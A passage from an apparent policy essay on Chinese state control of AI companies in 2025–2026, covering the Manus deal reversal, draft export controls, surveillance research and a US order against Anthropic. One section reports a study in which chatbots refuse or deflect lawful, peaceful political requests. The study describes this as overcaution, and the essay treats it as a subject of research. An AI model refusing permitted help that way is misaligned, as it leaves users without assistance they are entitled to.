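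DeepSeek's second funding round brought in more state money. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) lists the state-owned telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom among the new backers. China Mobile contributed about 7.7% of the capital in an investment vehicle that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, giving it an indirect stake of about 1.3%. The round valued DeepSeek at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion).

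These stakes are small, and their votes alone pose little threat to Liang's control. But small stakes can carry special rights. Golden shares in social media companies, for example, come with a board seat and can allow a veto over mergers or listings, according to Zhang. Shareholding records wouldn't necessarily reveal such rights at DeepSeek. Lin himself explains the state investors' presence in more ordinary terms, saying DeepSeek was short of chips and preferred investors who could provide computing power.

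### The Manus case

Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, makes an AI agent, software that carries out tasks with little supervision. In mid-2025 it moved to Singapore after raising $75 million in a round led by the American venture capital firm Benchmark. Meta bought it in December 2025 for about $2 billion. In April 2026 the NDRC ordered Meta to undo the purchase. Lin describes the order as China's first use of its foreign-investment security review to reverse a completed acquisition.

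By mid-June Meta had cut all operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). In August Manus announced that it would become independent again. Deccan Chronicle's *Manus AI To Resume 'Independent' Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2B Deal* (2026) reports that the separation meant deleting some data going back to late December, and that the company urged affected users to make backups. By early September Manus was operating under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

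A Chinese agency could undo an American buyer's deal for Manus, a company in Singapore, under security review measures that took effect in January 2021. The NDRC and the commerce ministry administer the measures together. They cover foreign investments made in China "directly or indirectly", including purchases of a Chinese company's shares or assets. If officials prohibit an investment that has already gone through, the investor has to dispose of the shares or assets and restore the earlier position. Manus was probably covered because of the word "indirectly". On that reading, buying the Singapore company also meant buying technology and business interests that originated in China, wherever the company was headquartered.

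Officials had a second legal route in export-control law. In 2026 they investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken it, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Export controls apply to technology that leaves China, so a start-up can break them by moving.

Neither power would let Chinese officials seize a company in Singapore, and the order worked because Meta complied. Still, it largely closed a route that other founders might have taken. That summer, regulators were consulting companies on how to keep the West from acquiring China's top start-ups, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*.

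The order came from the NDRC, which Zhang had counted in 2024 among the agencies that favoured growth over regulation. That was a fair description in 2023, but by 2026 the NDRC was enforcing national-security policy against one of the industry's most successful start-ups. Giving the planning agency more influence had made policy friendlier to AI companies only while the government's aim was to help them grow.

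### Controls on people, deals and exports

The Manus order was one of several controls in 2026. The government had advised leading researchers in 2025 to avoid the United States, and in 2026 it extended travel curbs to top AI staff at private companies. In early June it issued rules tightening control over overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology, data or national security. As far as is publicly known, the travel curbs and the rules were still in force in early December.

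Over the following weeks the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance, the start-up Z.ai and others to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Three people familiar with the talks described them to Reuters. The options covered both closed and open models. Officials also raised the possibility of treating the theft or leak of AI technology as a national-security offence, and of restricting who could fund start-ups. Legal experts had proposed a tiered system in May, with a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and a ban on releasing the most sensitive models publicly or using them outside China.

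A draft revision of China's catalogue of controlled technologies emerged on 16 October. Companies may not export technologies on the catalogue's prohibited list, and they need a licence to export those on its restricted list. The catalogue was already a tool of AI policy. In 2024 Zhang thought Beijing would almost certainly use restrictions dating from 2020 to stop ByteDance from selling TikTok's technology to American investors.

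The draft would add 40 technologies to China's export controls, 23 of them in AI. It would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents built for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading capabilities, would go on the restricted list. Chan (2026) notes in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size, though the draft names no models.

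The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but exempts access through websites, apps and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send requests to a model. The ministry distinguishes exporting a technology from selling a service. A German company that uses Qwen through an API sends questions to Alibaba's servers and receives answers, but it never holds the model's parameters. Alibaba can monitor its requests or cut off its access. If Alibaba installs the model on the German company's own servers, the parameters are in Germany, where the customer could copy or alter them and Chinese officials have little control over them. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) points out that the exemption also lets Chinese companies keep earning money from foreign customers.

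Open-weight releases are difficult to control because publishing a model's parameters makes them available to everyone at once. The draft excludes technology that is already public, so it doesn't cover models that people around the world have already downloaded. But a new model isn't public until its developer releases it, so the release is itself the export and the state's last chance to intervene. The draft promises simplified licensing for open-source exports.

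Exporters have had to register certain overseas technology transfers since 16 October, although the rest of the draft is not yet final. On 22 October, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another AI developer, had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them for use overseas. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) stresses that foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models, so the registrations gave them no new access. The registrations did establish that a company notifies the government before it releases a model openly. This seems to be a formality for now, but the algorithm registry also began as little more than a record, and within two years regulators were using it to hold back chatbots they weren't satisfied with.

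The commerce ministry's stated reasons include preventing misuse, such as AI that writes and modifies malicious software, and keeping AI "under human control". The draft only partly fits these aims. Hackers can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and its developer can't switch it off, so a rule aimed mainly at misuse would presumably be strictest on open releases, but the draft offers them the easiest licences. It makes more sense as a way to keep track of valuable technology without giving up the foreign users that open models have won. In July, FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) described the same tension between spreading Chinese models worldwide and containing the dangers of the most advanced ones.

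The October draft is also milder than some of the options officials had raised in the summer. Companies warned regulators about the effects of tighter controls, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, but it is unclear whether the warnings had any effect. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and the government doesn't appear to have issued final rules by early December.

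### Two accounts of the pattern

Singer and Sheehan explain the swings in Chinese AI policy by how strong the leadership feels. When China seems technologically vulnerable, it treats technology as a source of growth and loosens its hold, and when it feels strong, it reasserts control. They divide the record into four eras:

- From 2017 to early 2020, China believed it was catching up, and the state invested heavily and regulated little.
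- From 2020 to late 2022, confidence in Chinese AI and a rebounding economy made the crackdown seem affordable.
- From late 2022 to early 2025, ChatGPT and the slump brought the loosening.
- Since early 2025, DeepSeek has restored confidence while the economy has stayed weak.

In the earlier eras, technological confidence and the economy pushed policy in the same direction, but in the latest era they conflict. Singer and Sheehan did not predict which would have more influence on policy.

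Confidence seems to have been the main reason for the tighter controls of 2026, though fear also played a part. Officials tightened control while Chinese models were narrowing the gap with American ones, and restricting technology exports makes little sense unless there is demand abroad. But two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were also deeply worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, and feared that Washington would use it against China. The founder of 360, a large Chinese cybersecurity company, said that China needed a Mythos of its own. Discovering that an American model was ahead led Beijing to loosen its rules in 2023, but a similar discovery in 2026 gave it a reason to tighten them, which is the opposite of what the account predicts.

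The account can still hold if it separates two kinds of control. After 2022, officials loosened control over what companies could build and sell at home, but the main controls of 2026 restrict what leaves the country, whether a model, an engineer or a whole start-up. A government that has something worth stealing and fears its rival has good reason to impose the second kind, so strength and vulnerability can both lead to tighter controls. A more general problem is that nobody can observe the leadership's confidence directly. With only four eras to compare, it is easy to infer that confidence from the policies it is supposed to explain. The crackdown took place while American sanctions were exposing how much China depended on foreign chips, so it seems unlikely that the leadership felt strong in every area.

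Zhang describes a cycle in which regulation is first lax, then harsh, then lenient again. She saw the turn to harshness in the crackdown, when officials who had held back competed to show loyalty once the leadership signalled displeasure. The damage then frightens them into leniency. In 2024 she placed AI at the very start of this cycle and predicted that regulators were highly unlikely to act aggressively against large AI companies.

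Her mechanism explains the Manus case fairly well. Officials let a promising start-up leave for Singapore and stepped in only after an American company had bought it. Within months, they issued an unprecedented order, began investigating other start-ups and introduced new rules on overseas deals. Her mechanism explains the export controls less well, because the commerce ministry consulted the companies first, published a draft with broad exemptions and invited comments, whereas regulators halted Ant's listing suddenly.

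Her prediction has held up better in China than abroad. The best-known intervention of 2026 forced an American company to give up its purchase, and the large Chinese developers were present when officials discussed the new controls. A heavy penalty on one of those developers for how it treats users or competitors in China would be a much clearer sign that the harsh phase she describes has reached AI.

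## Whether control has strengthened the Chinese state

Chinese officials have halted a record share listing, fined Alibaba and made Meta give up a purchase, so few people doubt their command over firms. The argument about whether this has strengthened the Chinese state is usually about the other two kinds of power, political control and national capability. Those who think it has strengthened the state tend to cite surveillance and censorship, which concern political control, while those who think it has backfired tend to cite lost investment and missing start-ups, which concern national capability. Both sides could be right, since they are often judging different kinds of power.

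### Facial recognition and unrest

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) make the best-known argument that control and capability reinforce each other. Economists usually expect autocracies to innovate poorly, partly because people invest less when the state can seize the results. The paper proposes that AI can be an exception, because facial recognition helps an autocratic government keep order and the government's purchases help companies develop better AI.

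To test this, they took 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database that extracts events from news reports. They matched these with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 between facial-recognition companies and police or other security bodies. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. They used software registrations to track what the companies went on to develop.

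When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area usually centred on a city) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. But a booming city might have both more protests and a richer police force, so the researchers also used local weather to isolate the effect of unrest. Weather affects whether people take to the streets when unrest is breaking out elsewhere in China, and it presumably has little other effect on what the police buy months later. When the researchers used only the unrest predicted by local weather and unrest elsewhere, the estimated effect rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

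It was harder to establish whether the technology worked. Police buy the most AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison would make AI look as if it caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead measured how much protest-friendly weather increased unrest in each place. One standard deviation more police AI reduced that effect by about a quarter, and AI combined with high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no clear difference, which counts against the idea that cities that adopt more technology just have fewer protests. But only the weather was random, so cities with a lot of police AI may differ in other ways. The basic estimate is also statistically significant only at the 10% level, though it gets stronger when the team controls for population.

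The contracts also seem to have helped the companies. After winning its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company released about ten more software products over two years, an increase of 48.6%. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. These companies were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract in such a place came from another part of government. The team found no sign that facial-recognition companies without contracts lost out.

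The size of this benefit is less certain. Compared with other government contracts in equally restive places, security contracts led to almost ten extra products. The estimate falls to about four, and is no longer statistically significant, once the team controls for the size of the company and the contract. Beraja and colleagues reply that this control removes part of the real effect, since large contracts are one way police money helps. Their estimate based on predicted unrest remains significant. They acknowledge that most of the new products were modest improvements, and that they couldn't check whether facial recognition drew money and engineers away from other kinds of AI. They don't claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. In *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, Beraja told MIT News that the findings don't contradict earlier research linking democratic institutions to growth.

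I would not expect the same cycle to appear automatically in generative AI.

The cycle depends on the police being both a large customer and a source of data. A company that wins a police contract can gain access to huge collections of images and reuse what it learns in commercial products. A police contract offers much less to developers of language models, who train largely on text from the internet and sell mostly to businesses and the public. Their scarcest input is advanced chips, which police departments cannot supply. Chatbot developers also have to pay for the testing and filtering that the CAC requires, whereas the state pays facial-recognition companies to help it keep control. A similar cycle could still develop if security agencies began buying language models on a large scale, for example to monitor messages.

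### What Chinese chatbots refuse

Generative AI can also serve political control through what chatbots refuse to do. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors tolerated much criticism of the government but removed posts that could help people organise. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots make the same distinction, using four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi), four American ones and two small open-weight models.

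The main experiment used 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, covering eighteen topics in twelve versions each. The user wanted either to express an opinion or to organise other people, either supported or opposed the government, and lived in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Only the city names and the word for the government changed between places. The table gives the share of requests that the Chinese models openly refused in English, averaged over the three places.

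| | Expressing an opinion | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

The models refused to help organise support for the government more often than they refused to help criticise it. This is hard to explain if the restrictions were meant only to protect the government from criticism, but it fits an aim of preventing collective action of any kind. The setting mattered even more. The Chinese models refused 86% of requests set in China, 24% of those set abroad and 28.5% of those set in invented places. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but refused to help with the same petition in China and pointed the user to official channels.

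The models were also less selective than the censors in the earlier research, since they refused about 42% of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone. But when Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of acting on them, three of the four correctly labelled such criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time. The fourth, Doubao, refused to classify some of the requests. The models may refuse this criticism because a forbidden answer is worse for a developer than an unhelpful one, but the team couldn't rule out the effects of training data or general safety training.

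Liu and colleagues argue that this overcaution harms the state, because leaders learn about corruption and failed policies from public criticism. The harm may be smaller than they suggest, because a chatbot company still has the user's question even when its model refuses to answer, and officials could ask for it.

The models deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese, for instance by heavily qualifying an answer or recommending official channels, compared with about 2% in English. An audit that counted only open refusals would miss these deflections. The models' extra reluctance to help people organise was almost the same in both languages, but the gap in refusals between requests about China and requests about other countries was 42 percentage points smaller in Chinese. Counting deflections as refusals reduced this difference between the languages but did not eliminate it. The Chinese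 results are preliminary because AI reviewers coded them and the team had not yet resolved the reviewers' disagreements.

These results don't prove that Chinese regulation caused the refusals, and Liu and colleagues don't claim they do. The American models showed a weaker version of the same pattern, refusing 23% of requests about China and almost none about other places. The Chinese models also stopped refusing many requests when the team reworded them. The experiment shows that the models' limits resemble the Party's concerns, but it doesn't measure whether Chinese citizens organise less as a result.

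### Price wars and provincial rivalry

Officials can stop a company from doing something much more easily than they can make thousands of companies carry out a plan. Lin argues that market competition has driven China's progress in AI as much as state direction has, and that Beijing struggles to control this competition. Chinese commentators call this kind of destructive competition "involution".

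His first example is ByteDance's decision in May 2024 to cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, which Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed with their own cuts within days. Companies also poach one another's researchers, sometimes for millions, instead of training new ones. More than thirty provincial governments back rival AI companies, often against Beijing's priorities. In its AI plan, Anhui gives competition with other regions as the reason for its investments. In 2025 the central government launched a campaign urging industries, including AI, to compete on quality instead of price. DeepSeek nevertheless announced in 2026 that it would permanently cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75%.

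Lin, a former CIA analyst, wants to persuade Washington that policies aimed only at Beijing's plans will miss much of what drives Chinese AI. His examples support that, but they can't show how much of the progress came from competition. Provincial subsidies are also state action, so they are evidence that Beijing has trouble coordinating the state, not that the state is weak compared with companies. The campaign against price wars was an appeal, not an order, so DeepSeek's price cut doesn't show what would happen if officials ordered the company to stop.

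Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, sees the same rivalry as more deliberately designed. She starts from an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". The state plans the energy supply, data centres, chips and training of engineers, then invites companies to compete using these resources. Since 2022, for example, a national programme has moved computing to western and northern regions with cheap land and electricity. Yu calls this "managed pluralism", meaning that many companies compete within a system the state builds and governs.

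Yu's account explains how heavy state involvement and fierce competition can coexist, but it also makes the state's success harder to test. The state looks effective when companies follow its plan, and when they fight one another, that can count as part of the plan too. The price wars are a useful test because Beijing has said it wants them to end, and so far they support Lin's view.

### Why capability is hard to attribute to control

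After the crackdown, there were fewer start-ups and less investment in the industries most exposed to the big platforms, but this is weak evidence about the effect on AI developers. The 2026 controls might affect them more, particularly if the Manus order drives founders, engineers and investors away. Officials were evidently worried about departures, since they investigated start-ups that had moved abroad and restricted travel by leading staff. These measures also make the number of departures a poor guide to discontent, because unhappy engineers may be unable to leave and a founder who sets up in Singapore from the beginning isn't counted as having left.

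Lin writes that every Chinese founder building for foreign markets now expects the state to step in eventually. That is plausible, but he does not say how many founders have changed their plans. DeepSeek, the best-known company, has still raised two large funding rounds. Its main backers were Chinese, though, and a small start-up that would once have sought American venture capital may find that money much harder to replace.

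The larger difficulty is that the United States is also holding Chinese AI back. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest for AI. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate how much power its computers could use, and Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the chips in operation matched about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

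China is short of advanced chips, not buildings or electricity. It has more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds, compared with 56 in the United States, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and say American export controls limit Huawei's ability to expand. A particular bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips quickly enough to keep them busy. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028.

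Chinese developers have got around the shortage partly by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of this computing power. According to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects to need a year or more between releases if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.ai's next flagship model is already behind schedule. One source attributed the delay partly to American companies' better defences against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

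Beijing has made the chip shortage worse in one respect. Lin reports that it blocks Chinese companies from buying some advanced American chips they could legally import, to steer demand towards Huawei. Here control directly reduces capability, at least for now. The government is betting that guaranteed customers will help Huawei catch up, but it will take years to find out whether the benefit outweighs the loss of the models Chinese companies can't train in the meantime.

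The effect of party-state control is hard to isolate because no comparable Chinese AI developers are free of it. Comparing periods doesn't solve the problem, because Chinese and American policies changed at about the same times. Beijing loosened its rules in 2023, just after Washington first restricted advanced chips. Beijing's draft export controls and Washington's rule on overseas computing came about a month apart in late 2026, so a slowdown in 2027 would have at least two possible causes. For the same reasons, neither DeepSeek's rise nor Z.ai's delay shows whether control works.

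The answer also depends on what counts as capability. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a US congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI as a powerful tool and were not aiming for artificial general intelligence. By that standard, adoption matters more than having the biggest data centre, and China does much better. Everlyn and colleagues report that Doubao has 345 million monthly users. Lin cites a study in which Chinese open-weight models accounted for 17.1% of global model downloads, compared with an American share of 15.9%.

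### Washington's order to Anthropic

The US government, like China's, can abruptly overrule a leading AI company. On 12 June 2026, three days after the American company Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to cut off every foreign national's access to both models. According to *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

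The Commerce Department issued the order after officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The order was an export-control directive. American export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, which may explain why the order extended to Anthropic's staff. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Egan (2026), a former government legal adviser, describes the controls as "unprecedented".

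*US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by 1 July the department had agreed to lift the controls on both models. Fable, the version for the general public, returned with new safeguards, but a week later Mythos was still available only to some trusted American organisations, according to The Straits Times.

The episode resembles Chinese practice. Washington used a foreign trade law to control a domestic company, much as Beijing did when it investigated start-ups that had moved abroad. Anthropic said it received no specific details of the security concern, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access* (2026), just as the CAC withheld its security findings on Didi. The American order was stricter than China's draft export controls in that it covered online access, which the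 draft exempts.

China's system is more distinctive in how much of a company's ordinary business it covers. The June order concerned who could use two models and lasted less than three weeks. Chinese developers need the CAC's approval to launch a public chatbot and must keep its answers within political limits, and their leading researchers may be unable to travel freely. Companies also respond differently in public. Anthropic obeyed the order but openly disputed the reasons for it, whereas Alibaba waived even its right to a hearing.
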